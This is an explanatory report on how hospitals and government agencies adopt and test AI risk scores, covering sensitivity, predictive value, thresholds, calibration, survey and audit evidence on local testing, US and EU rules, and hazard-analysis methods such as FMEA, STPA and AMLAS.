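# Safety processes for AI risk scores that organisations adopt faster than they can test

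## What a risk score is and how its errors are counted

A risk score is a number or category that software assigns to a person or case to show how likely a particular outcome is. Hospitals use scores to estimate the chance that a patient will develop a dangerous infection, welfare offices and tax agencies to estimate the chance that a claim or return is wrong, and courts and police to estimate the chance that someone will reoffend. The hospital or agency that uses the score (the deploying organisation) often buys it from a vendor that built it using data about other people. Many deploying organisations start acting on scores before checking them on their own cases, and the people scored bear the consequences of the mistakes.

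### From data to a decision

Hospital risk scores often predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) studied a sepsis model that the records company Epic builds into its hospital software. The model combines 66 features and gives each patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Each hospital system chooses a threshold, and when a patient's score reaches or exceeds it, the software flags the patient with an alert that prompts the clinician to consider treatment. Epic suggests a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation.

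Either kind of error can hurt the patient. A missed case delays antibiotics and fluids, and prompt treatment is associated with lower mortality. A false alert can lead to antibiotics or other treatment that the patient does not need, as *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Model for Early Prediction* points out. False alerts also harm other patients, because clinicians who see too many lose trust and stop responding. *Progress in sepsis prediction models* discusses this problem, which is called alarm fatigue.

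The benefits case comes from Britain, where new claimants of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance to cover bills before their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) scores these requests for fraud. According to *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's public record of the tool, the model takes live data from the claim and produces a probability that the request is fraudulent. High-risk requests go to an employee, who reviews the available information and approves or declines the advance. The employee does not see the score or know that the model sent the case.

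A false flag delays payment to an honest claimant. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment of the same tool, reports a median delay of one day for flagged requests that staff then approved; the department paid unflagged requests the same day. A missed case costs public money and can leave the claimant with an overpayment that the department later recovers as debt. In other benefit checks, a miss can leave a claimant underpaid. DWP is now testing a model to choose which existing Universal Credit claims receive a Targeted Case Review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that a claim at risk of being incorrect may be paying too little as well as too much.

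False flags can do far more harm than the loss of a day. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how HMRC, the British tax authority, looked for Child Benefit claimants who had moved abroad. HMRC matched claims against travel records and didn't use a score, but a wrong match affects a claimant in the same way as a wrong flag. In the 2025 rollout HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended payments immediately while it asked claimants for proof of residence. Many of them received a 14-page letter with over 70 questions. The auditors estimated that 38% of the matches HMRC investigated were ineligible, and that 59% were eligible or dropped out after a payroll check. The advances model and the travel match both flag honest people, and how much harm follows depends largely on what the organisation does between the flag and the claimant's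 chance to answer.

### Counting the errors

To count errors, someone has to know the ground truth, which is what was actually true of each person scored. In practice this comes from a record. DWP counts a flag as correct if the reviewing employee declined the advance. Tuttle and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis once staff had ordered antibiotics and a body-fluid culture and the patient's organ-failure score had risen by two points.

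Take an invented example of 10,000 cases. The base rate, the share of all cases in which the outcome is truly present, is 2%, so there are 200 true cases and 9,800 others. Two further numbers describe the tool at its chosen threshold:

- Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags. Here it is 80%, which gives 160 true flags and 40 misses.
- Specificity is the share of the other cases that the system leaves unflagged. Here it is 90%, which leaves 8,820 people alone and wrongly flags 980.

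| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Other cases | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,140 | 8,860 | 10,000 |

The positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true cases: 160 out of 1,140, or 14%. About six of every seven people flagged are false alarms, from a tool with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The reason is that other cases outnumber true ones by 49 to 1, so a 10% error rate among them swamps the 160 correct flags. As a formula:

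positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

Staff who receive a flag need the positive predictive value, because they know the case is flagged but not whether the flag is correct. Sensitivity and specificity start from the true outcome and measure how often the tool got it right, as *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) explains. Overall accuracy is the least helpful figure when the outcome is rare. The invented tool is right in 89.8% of cases, but a tool that never flagged anyone would be right in 98%.

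The example is realistic. In the study by Tuttle and colleagues, 3.3% of 31,951 hospital stays involved sepsis. At a threshold of 25, the model had a sensitivity of 62%, a specificity of 87.6% and a positive predictive value of 14.5%.

Change the base rate and the same tool looks quite different. With sensitivity and specificity held fixed, the invented tool would have a positive predictive value of 67% where a fifth of cases are true, and 4% where one in 200 is. Van Calster and colleagues work through a model that estimates the chance of cancer in women due for surgery on an ovarian tumour. Of 894 women, 49% had cancer. At a threshold of 10% the model flagged 578 women, of whom 414 had cancer, and it missed 20. Its specificity was only 64%, well below that of the invented tool, yet 72% of its flags were correct. A vendor's figure for positive predictive value therefore does not transfer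 to a hospital or office with a different base rate. (Sensitivity and specificity can shift between sites too, which makes things worse.)

Some deploying organisations do not know their base rate. DWP reports that its advances model is 2.9 times more effective at finding fraud than a randomised comparison sample. If that sample mirrored all requests, 2.9 would fit a positive predictive value of 6% at a base rate of 2%, or 58% at a base rate of 20%. About 94% of flagged requests would be legitimate in the first case, and 42% in the second. Peter Schofield, the department's top official, wrote in a letter to a parliamentary committee that DWP has no formal random enquiry programme to measure the exact share of fraudulent requests (*DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, 2025). The letter does give a count of successes, about 7,000 flagged requests that staff rejected over three years. Without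 the number of flagged requests that staff approved, outsiders cannot calculate an error rate.

Totals can also hide differences in error rates between groups. In DWP's fairness assessment, claimants aged 55 to 65 were 2.8 times as likely to be flagged as those aged 35 to 44, and their flags were 58% as likely to be correct. DWP decided to retrain the model and kept using it. In the sepsis study, specificity was 99.2% for patients under 34 and 67.8% for those over 69, so older patients without sepsis were far more likely to set off an alert.

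### Moving the threshold

Lowering the threshold catches more true cases but also wrongly flags more people, and raising it does the reverse. The table shows the results of three thresholds on the invented 10,000 cases.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | True flags | Missed | False flags | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 80% | 180 | 20 | 1,960 | 8% |
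| Middle | 80% | 90% | 160 | 40 | 980 | 14% |
| High | 60% | 97% | 120 | 80 | 294 | 29% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle finds 40 more true cases but adds 686 false flags, about 17 for each extra case. Lowering it again, from middle to low, finds another 20 cases and adds 980 false flags, or 49 for each. Whether the extra cases justify the extra false flags depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false flag, and no statistic can settle that. Van Calster and colleagues argue that the people who set a threshold should start by weighing those harms. In their cancer example, a threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one that a patient needed. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%, so they disagreed a good deal about how many unnecessary operations to accept.

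Net benefit is a measure that accounts for how much worse a miss is than a false flag. If a miss is nine times as bad, it counts each true flag as 1 and subtracts a ninth for each false flag. The high threshold then scores 87, the middle one 51 and the low one −38. Flagging nobody scores 0, so using this tool at the low threshold would do more harm than not using it. If a miss were 100 times as bad, the order would reverse and the low threshold would score highest, at 160.

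Staff time also limits the choice of threshold, because flags don't help if nobody has time to read them. The low threshold produces 2,140 cases to review, compared with 1,140 at the middle one. *Progress in sepsis prediction models* recommends that hospitals consider their beds and staffing when they set thresholds.

### Why a good AUC does not settle the matter

Vendors and researchers often sum up a score in one number, the AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen other case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. All three rows of the last table can come from one score with an AUC of about 0.93, if the scores of true and other cases follow bell curves of equal spread. A score with a single AUC can therefore help at one threshold and do net harm at another. Van Calster and colleagues state that there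 is no AUC above which a model can be called "useful".

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. In an example from Van Calster and colleagues, dividing every probability from the ovarian model by 100 leaves the AUC unchanged, but even a woman at extremely high risk then falls below the threshold for advanced surgery. The division ruins the model's calibration, which is the agreement between predicted and observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about 20% of cases scored 20% turn out true. Smaller calibration errors are easy to overlook. The real ovarian model had an AUC of 0.91 in those 894 women, but 23% more of them had cancer than its probabilities implied, so a doctor who used a 10% threshold was in effect applying a higher one. *Beyond AUC*, a review of prediction models in cancer care, advises against clinical use of any model with a high AUC but poor calibration and no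 net benefit.

The figure also depends on what the analyst counts as a case. Tuttle and colleagues first used one score per hospital stay. For patients with sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours before it began, and for other patients it was the highest of the whole stay. This method gave an AUC of 0.86. They then checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed a recent high score within eight hours, which is closer to what a ward clinician faces. For the same model and patients, the AUC fell to 0.62 and the positive predictive value to 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

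Even a correct flag helps only if it comes early enough to change what staff do. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a study of an earlier version of the model in two emergency departments, found a median warning time of zero minutes.

### Fast adoption and slow outcomes

An organisation can buy a score and start using it within weeks, or sooner if the score is a feature of software it already runs. The outcomes needed to test the score may not be known for months or years. A court that uses a score to predict reoffending within two years must wait two years to learn how its first cases turned out. Even a benefits enquiry takes time to settle. HMRC opened its enquiries between August and October 2025. Of those for claimants who proved eligible, it had completed about 76% by mid-November and 93% by the end of December.

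Rare outcomes slow testing further. Suppose an office handles 500 cases a month at the invented base rate of 2%. After three months it has seen about 30 true cases. If the tool flagged 24 of them, the office would estimate sensitivity at 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 63% to 90%. Misses are even harder to find because they are among the unflagged cases that nobody reviews. In the 10,000-case example, about one unflagged case in 220 is a miss, so a check of 500 of them would find about two. DWP does send a random sample of low-risk requests to its reviewers for this purpose.

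A deploying organisation can gather evidence at six points. It can run the score on past records, where it already knows the outcomes. It can hold a silent trial, running the system on live cases without showing the output to anyone who makes the decisions. In a pilot, scores affect real decisions for a limited time, so from this point on, errors affect people while the organisation is still gathering evidence. A staged rollout extends live use step by step, with each step depending on the results of the last. Monitoring compares scores with outcomes for as long as the tool is in use, partly to catch drift. Drift is a change over time in the cases, the data or their link to the outcome that makes a score less accurate. Finally, if the organisation withdraws the score, it can compare cases handled with and without it. The decision to withdraw is easier with a stopping rule, a result chosen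 in advance at which the organisation pauses or ends use.

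## What rules require and what surveys and audits find

The best evidence on how many organisations test scores on their own cases comes from American hospitals. Each year the American Hospital Association sends a technology survey to the chief executive of every US hospital, and the person who knows most about the hospital's software, usually the chief information officer, answers it. The association began asking about predictive models in 2023. There is less evidence for tax, welfare and justice agencies, and it comes mainly from the agencies' own lists of their AI tools and from auditors who examine a handful of cases.

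### How many hospitals test their models

Paige Nong, a health policy researcher at the University of Minnesota, and colleagues analysed the 2023 answers in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*. According to McDill's (2025) summary, *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools*, 65% of 2,425 acute-care hospitals used predictive models. Of those users, 61% had evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% for bias. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI*, from the federal health IT office (ASTP/ONC, 2025), reported higher figures for 2024, when 71% of hospitals used predictive models and, of those users, 82% evaluated them for accuracy and 74% for bias.

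Most of the apparent one-year rise in testing, 21 percentage points for accuracy and 30 for bias, comes from how the two teams counted. The association asked what share of a hospital's models "have been evaluated using data from your hospital or health system", and the possible answers were all, most, some, few, none and don't know. The 82% includes hospitals that tested only a few of their models, while the 61% appears to include only those that tested all or most. Both teams started from the same 2,425 hospitals for 2023, and the federal office's "all or most" figures for that year are 63% for accuracy and 44% for bias. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports 62.6% and 45%, using the "all or most" rule on the same survey.

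The table gives the federal office's breakdown for hospitals that use predictive models. (The association did not ask about checks after launch in 2023.)

| Check on the hospital's own data | All or most models | Some or few models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 2023 | 63% | 17% | 80% |
| Accuracy, 2024 | 71% | 11% | 82% |
| Bias, 2023 | 44% | 29% | 73% |
| Bias, 2024 | 57% | 17% | 74% |
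| Evaluation or monitoring after launch, 2024 | 58% | 20% | 79% |

The totals hardly changed, but the "all or most" share rose by 8 percentage points for accuracy and 13 for bias, most likely because hospitals that already tested some models began testing more of them. The share of hospitals using predictive models rose from 66% to 71%. Adoption was ahead of testing in both years, but the gap narrowed. Together, these figures imply that about 24% of all hospitals in 2023 used predictive models without reporting accuracy tests on most of them, and about 21% in 2024. For bias, the shares were about 37% and 31%.

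In 2024, only 3% to 5% of users answered "none" when asked what testing they had done, depending on the question, but 15% answered "don't know" for accuracy, 21% for bias and 18% for checks after launch. A chief information officer may not have heard of a test that a clinical department or the parent company ran. But if the person who knows most about the software cannot say whether anyone tested a model, test results probably did not influence the decision to use it.

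*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports that, of the hospitals that used predictive models in 2024, 46.7% did all three checks for most or all of their models, and 32.6% did none of the three for most or all of their models. The paper's discussion overstates the second finding by describing these hospitals as following none of the practices, since a hospital that tested some of its models could also be in this group. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of hospital AI, gives 70.7% as the share of adopting hospitals that assessed accuracy, without mentioning that the figure covers only those that assessed most or all of their models.

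Everson and colleagues also examined whether hospitals that test thoroughly adopt new tools sooner. They compared hospitals already using generative AI (software that writes text, such as draft clinical notes) with hospitals that planned to start within a year. After adjustment for size, vendor and other traits, hospitals that did all three checks were 12 percentage points less likely to be in the group already using it than hospitals that did only one. The survey can't show what caused this, but the result fits the authors' suggestion that the record vendor and the budget drive adoption more than the capacity to test does.

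### Which hospitals test least

The federal office also broke down the 2024 answers by type of hospital. The last three columns of this table are shares of the hospitals that use predictive models, and the number of those hospitals matches the "all or most" count.

| Type of hospital | Use predictive models | Tested accuracy | Tested bias | Checked after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
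| Part of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Rural | 56% | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| Urban | 81% | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Government-owned | 44% | 53% | 43% | 48% |
| Non-profit | 80% | 72% | 55% | 56% |
| For-profit | 69% | 83% | 83% | 81% |
| Customers of the leading record vendor | 90% | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Customers of other record vendors | 50% | 52% | 45% | 49% |

Independent hospitals test least on every measure. The share of them that tested accuracy fell from 44% in 2023 to 41% in 2024, while the share of system members rose from 66% to 76%. The gap by hospital size was smaller, with 65% of small hospitals testing accuracy, compared with 74% of large ones.

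Untested models are a problem beyond small hospitals, though. About 22% of all independent hospitals use predictive models without testing most of them for accuracy, compared with about 21% of system members. The shares are similar because independent hospitals are less likely to test models but also less likely to adopt them. Since more than two-thirds of hospitals belong to systems, most hospitals with untested models do too.

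The for-profit row needs to be read with some caution. In each year, its rates for accuracy and bias were identical (85% in 2023 and 83% in 2024), which would be odd if each hospital had answered separately. A few large chains may have given one answer for all their hospitals. If so, a single head-office policy, or a single mistaken answer, would count dozens of times in the national figures.

According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, Nong and colleagues found that hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test models locally, probably because building and testing take similar skills. About a quarter of hospitals that used models relied only on those from their record vendor. These hospitals are the most likely to have a model built on other hospitals' patients, and they have less expertise to check whether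 it works on their own patients.

Testing also varies with what the score is for. In the same study, hospitals that predicted inpatient risks were more likely to report local testing than hospitals that used models for outpatient follow-up or billing. The researchers suspected that hospitals wrongly see administrative scores as low-risk. Administrative uses also grew fastest. According to ASTP/ONC, the share of users with a billing model rose from 36% to 61% between 2023 and 2024, and the share with a scheduling model rose from 51% to 67%. Administrative scores can still hurt patients. If a clinic double-books people its model predicts will miss their appointments, those who do turn up wait longer or get less time.

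### What the survey answers leave open

The survey cannot show whether hospitals test before launch, because the accuracy question does not specify when the testing took place. A hospital that measured a sepsis alert's sensitivity two years after switching it on would give the same answer as one that measured it beforehand. The separate question about checks after launch does not resolve this, because a hospital can answer yes to both questions based on one study done after launch.

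The words "your hospital or health system" also let a small rural hospital count a test on patients at its system's main city hospital. The two places may have different base rates, so the result may not hold at the rural hospital. No question covers the size of the test, its result or what the hospital did about the result. An analyst could truthfully tick "evaluated" after running a model on 200 old records, finding that it performed poorly and leaving it running, or after reporting only an AUC.

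Self-reports probably overstate how much hospitals test overall, although nobody has measured by how much. The response rate was 58% in 2023 and 51% in 2024. Huang and colleagues found that non-respondents were more often small, rural and outside any system, like the hospitals that test least. Both research teams gave extra weight to respondents of those types, which corrects for size and location but not for the possibility that hospitals with good testing programmes are more willing to fill in a survey about them.

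Hospitals can have a committee overseeing AI without testing their models. In 2024, only 3% of hospitals using predictive models said that nobody was accountable for evaluating them, and 74% named more than one party. Yet 29% did not report accuracy tests on most of their models, and 43% did not report bias tests on most. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI adoption is outpacing health system governance* describes a 2025 survey of 233 health systems in which nearly 70% of finance chiefs reported some governance structure for AI, up from 40% a year earlier.

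Newer figures exist for use but not for testing. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed answers from 2,203 hospitals to the 2025 survey and found that 69% used predictive models and 57% used ones built into the record system. The 57% is not comparable with the 71% reported for 2024, because the association had reworded the question and Richwine and colleagues counted "don't know" as not using, whereas the federal office had left those answers out. Hospitals do not seem to be giving these scores up, judging by a rough comparison for one use. In 2025, 70% of all hospitals used AI to predict the course or risks of inpatients' illnesses, compared with about 65% implied by the 2024 figures.

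The American Hospital Association repeated the testing questions in its *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025). It also asked hospitals what share of their tools they hold development and testing information for. Richwine and colleagues do not report the answers, so the most recent national testing rates date from mid-2024. In its 2026 form (American Hospital Association, 2026), the association repeated the questions again and asked for the first time whether a sepsis algorithm is in routine use or in a pilot. It still did not ask whether testing came before launch.

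### What US device law covers

According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, Nong and colleagues suggested that a hospital might skip testing because of the cost, or because it expects little harm, has too little technical skill, has no financial incentive or believes that nobody requires testing. That belief is largely right about testing for accuracy.

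US law regulates some medical software as a device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires evidence that such software is safe and effective before it is sold, as the American Hospital Association's *AHA Response to HHS RFI on AI in Health Care* notes. The manufacturer must provide this evidence, and the hospital that buys the product does not have to repeat the tests on its own patients. The manufacturer's study may come from hospitals with a different base rate.

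Many scores do not legally count as medical devices. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded administrative software, such as billing and scheduling tools, from device law, along with decision-support software that meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work by displaying or analysing medical information about a patient, and it must support a health professional's decision. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

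The last condition is hard for risk scores to meet. A doctor can check a reminder about a penicillin allergy much more easily than a sepsis score that combines dozens of features. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA treated software as a device if it detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and raises an alarm. The FDA loosened its approach in revised guidance in January 2026, saying it would not enforce device requirements against some software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate. The hospital survey has no question on whether a model is a device, so it can't show how many of the models in use the FDA has reviewed.

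Two other federal rules touch on testing. A 2024 health department rule made developers of certified record systems give users information for evaluating AI tools. The department proposed in December 2025 to drop much of it. A civil rights rule, also from 2024, requires hospitals that take federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination by the decision tools they use. It does not require them to measure sensitivity or calibration. Jain, Goto and colleagues (2025), a group of heart specialists writing in the journal *Circulation*, judged that local validation, bias checks and monitoring still vary considerably. This is expert opinion rather than a count, but it matches the survey.

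### Audits of government agencies

US federal agencies, unlike hospitals, have an explicit duty to test. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memo M-25-21, which calls an AI use "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on someone's rights or safety. Before such a use begins, the agency must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world results and write an impact assessment. Afterwards it must monitor the system, train the staff who use it, keep human oversight and offer affected people a way to appeal. If a vendor will not share its model, the agency must test it another way, for example by sending the system cases and studying the output.

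The memo gave agencies a year, until April 2026, to put these practices in place for high-impact uses, and required them to stop any use that did not comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing, and can certify a small, time-limited pilot to exempt it from the full list. The words "principal basis" may create the broadest exception. An agency could argue that a score which only picks cases for an employee to review, as the British benefits model does, is not the principal basis for any decision, even if a person's payment stops during the review.

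GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, gives an idea of how much there is to test at one agency. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, listed 10 AI uses in August 2022 and 126 in June 2025. The IRS was still developing 77 of the 126, and not all of them are risk scores. The uses range from answering taxpayers' questions to helping select organisations for audit. Some of the increase may also come from staff getting better at reporting tools they already had.

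GAO also found that the IRS had left out several AI tools that officials said it had contracted to help build criminal cases. More than a quarter of the entries did not explain how the use would benefit the agency, which makes it hard to define a successful test. The research group that does much of the agency's AI work told the auditors that it had lost 63 employees who worked on AI full-time or part-time, although the IRS planned to use more AI. Earlier GAO reports had examined several IRS applications of AI and made 16 recommendations to improve their design, documentation and effectiveness. By December 2025 the IRS had carried out two of them.

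GAO's work on the inventory did not measure whether any score was accurate. A Treasury inspector general did check for testing documents, and reported in September 2026 that four of the five high-impact uses it examined had none. Five cases are too few to give a rate for a whole department. Even if the auditors had drawn them at random, the true share without documents could lie anywhere between about 28% and 99%. The finding also does not by itself prove that the agency missed the memo's deadline. It was published five months after that date, but auditors gather their evidence well before they publish.

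A missing document does not prove that nobody ran a test. Staff may have run one without filing the results, or the vendor may hold them. For the people scored, though, an undocumented test is in practice not very different from no test, because nobody outside the team can check how it counted errors or which threshold it used, and a later team has no baseline for detecting drift. A complete file can also be misleading. An auditor who ticks off a testing report has confirmed only that the report exists, and it may describe a weak test run on old records.

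In California, the reach of a rule on automated decisions depends heavily on whether agencies think it applies to them. A 2023 state law requires an inventory of high-risk automated decision systems, meaning those that assist or replace human judgement in decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect. State agencies reported no such systems one year and six the next. The true number is unlikely to have risen from zero to six in a year, since the state had already used software to screen unemployment claims for fraud. The law covers systems that "assist" a decision, so a score that an employee reviews should count. However, agencies classify their own systems, and if an agency decides its score is not high-risk, the score is left out of the inventory before anyone asks whether it was tested.

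### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts duties on both the company that builds a score and the organisation that uses it. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits, or to reduce or reclaim them, systems that triage emergency patients, and systems that police use to assess the risk that someone will offend or reoffend. The Act bans any prediction of crime that relies only on profiling or personality traits. A provider can argue that a listed system poses too little risk to count as high-risk, unless it profiles individuals, as most risk scores do. According to the Act's preamble, systems that tax agencies use for administrative proceedings should not count as law enforcement, so a score that selects tax returns for audit may fall outside the high-risk list.

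The provider has the heavier duties. Before sale, it must test the system against measures and thresholds it set in advance, and its data must suit the setting where customers will use the system. It must also state the system's accuracy in the instructions and keep collecting evidence after the sale.

A deploying organisation must follow those instructions, put trained people in charge of oversight and make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative. It must monitor the system, suspend it if a serious risk appears, and keep its logs for at least six months. Public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. No article expressly requires the deploying organisation to measure sensitivity or positive predictive value on its own cases before it starts using the system. On this point the American memo is stricter than the European law, since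 it makes the agency responsible for testing.

As adopted, the Act applied the high-risk duties to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI inside products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. A deploying organisation should therefore take its date from the amended text, not the 2024 version. The Act as adopted also exempts high-risk systems that were already on the market at the start date unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

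## What safety engineering asks for before release

US device law and the EU's AI Act put the heaviest testing duties on the company that builds a risk score. A hospital that buys one still has to work out what could go wrong when its own staff use it. Safety engineers have worked on such problems since the 1940s, first for weapons and later for spacecraft, aircraft and nuclear plants. Before a system is released, they write down how it could hurt someone, what will prevent the harm and what evidence they have that these safeguards will work.

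A hypothetical hospital has bought a sepsis alert that scores every adult inpatient every 15 minutes. When a score reaches the threshold, the software sends a message to a nurse's phone. The nurse checks the patient and calls a doctor, who decides whether to order blood cultures and antibiotics. The hospital admits 1,000 adults a month, and 33 of them develop sepsis. If the alert performs as Tuttle and colleagues found for the Epic model, it will flag about 140 patients a month, 120 of them wrongly, and miss 12 or 13 patients with sepsis.

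### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) takes a system apart and lists how each part can fail. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, set out the steps. The analyst writes down what each part must do and the ways it can go wrong. Each failure gets three scores from 1 to 10, for how severe its effect would be, how often its cause is likely to occur and how hard it is to detect. Multiplying the three gives a risk priority number, and the team works on the highest numbers first. (The paper prints the detection scale the other way round, which would push hidden failures down the list. Standard practice gives 10 to the failures that are hardest to detect.)

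Here are four rows for the invented hospital, with invented scores.

| Failure | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model scores a patient with sepsis below the threshold | No alert, late treatment | 9 | 10 | 5 | 450 |
| Lab results reach the software hours late | Score stays low, late alert | 8 | 4 | 7 | 224 |
| Message goes to a nurse who has left the shift | Nobody responds | 9 | 3 | 6 | 162 |
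| Model flags a patient without sepsis | Wasted time, sometimes needless antibiotics | 3 | 10 | 2 | 60 |

The exercise can reveal problems that testing the model's accuracy on old records would miss. The two middle rows give two examples, a slow lab feed and a phone carried by the wrong person, and a hospital can fix both before launch.

FMEA scores each row separately, so it can miss harms that come from a combination of rows. False alerts come last in the table, yet a nurse who has answered six of them may be slow to answer a seventh alert that is real. Multiplying the scores is also a problem, because they are ranks and not quantities. A failure that kills but is rare and easy to spot (10 × 2 × 2) gets the same 40 as a minor nuisance (2 × 4 × 5). The scores may also be little more than guesses. A researcher whom Rismani and colleagues interviewed said that for many social harms of machine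 learning, nobody knows whether the probability is 10% or 90%.

### System-theoretic process analysis

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in the early 2000s that accidents in complex systems often happen when every part works as designed but the parts, including the people, interact in a way that nobody controlled. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which she developed with John Thomas, therefore starts from the harm and works back to the decisions that could lead to it, without assigning probabilities.

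Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied the method to a real model that predicts sepsis in premature babies at a Dutch hospital. Clinicians were not yet using its output. The same four steps work for the invented hospital.

First, the team lists the losses, meaning anything people value that could be lost, and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the whole system, including the people in it. On the ward, one hazard is that a patient has sepsis and nobody able to treat it knows. Another is that a patient without sepsis is receiving strong antibiotics. Next, the team draws a diagram of who or what directs whom, and what information comes back. On the ward, the software prompts the nurse, the nurse calls the doctor and the doctor orders treatment, while test results and vital signs flow back to all three.

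In the third step, the team takes each action in the diagram and looks for four ways in which it could be unsafe.

| Action | Missing | Wrong | Badly timed | Too long or too short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alerts the nurse | Patient has sepsis and no alert comes | Patient does not have sepsis | Alert comes after organ damage has begun | Alert repeats every 15 minutes after treatment has started |
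| Doctor orders tests and treatment | Doctor ignores a correct alert | Doctor treats a patient who does not need it | Doctor waits for a second alert | Doctor stops antibiotics because the score fell |

In the last step, the team works out how each unsafe action could happen. A doctor might ignore a correct alert after a run of false ones, or because the message gives no reason for the high score. They might also assume a patient is well because the software hasn't raised an alert. The team can then write a requirement to address each cause. For example, the hospital could cap the number of alerts per shift, call a second clinician if nobody responds within 30 minutes, and continue its routine sepsis checks on patients without alerts.

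Rismani and colleagues found 12 unsafe actions in the clinical use of the Dutch model. Their most useful finding, which came from the diagram, was that control depends on whether doctors may ignore the alert. If they may, they direct the software and treat its output as information. If the hospital requires them to act on it, the software in effect directs them, and every false alert leads more directly to treatment. The model and its AUC are the same in both cases, so no test of the model could detect the difference. The researchers also analysed how the developers built the training data, and identified as a hazard any input that exists only because a doctor already suspects sepsis. A model trained on such inputs can perform very well on past records without giving doctors any new information.

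STPA has its own weaknesses. The authors recommend finding two to five explanations for each unsafe action, so 12 actions produce 24 to 60, and the method doesn't rank them for a hospital that can deal with only ten. Results also depend on who does the analysis. Rismani and colleagues left nurses and parents out of their diagram of clinical use for simplicity, but another team might have started with the nurse, who is often the first to see that a baby is unwell.

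### Safety cases and AMLAS

A safety case turns the lists produced by hazard analysis into an argument that someone else can check. According to *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, a study protocol, the nuclear industry used safety cases first, and British petrochemical plants, railways and the military followed. The protocol contrasts safety cases with compliance, where people assume a technology is safe because it meets certain technical standards. Whoever writes a safety case has to explain why the technology is safe enough for a specific use in a specific setting.

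For the invented hospital, a small part of the case might read as follows:

- **Claim:** nurses will respond to a correct alert within 30 minutes, day and night.
- **Argument:** each ward gets few enough alerts to handle, every message reaches someone on duty, and a second clinician gets any message that goes unanswered.
- **Evidence:** a count of the alerts that the chosen threshold would have produced last month, a log of test messages sent on every shift, and the results of a timed drill.

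A reader can challenge any line of this. For example, the drill may have taken place on a quiet afternoon, or last month may have been unusually calm.

Researchers at the University of York published a version for machine learning in 2021, called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). It has six stages, and each adds a piece of argument and evidence to the safety case:

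1. Describe the system, its setting and the hazards to which the model could contribute.
2. Turn these into requirements for the model, such as a minimum sensitivity at the chosen threshold, including when lab results are missing.
3. Show that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough for those requirements.
4. Record how the developers built the model and why they made their main choices.
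5. Check the model against the requirements, using data that the developers have not seen.
6. Check it again inside the real system, where feeds fail and staff respond in their own way.

A hospital that buys its alert from a vendor can do the first two stages and the last two itself, but it needs the vendor's records to cover the data and how the model was built.

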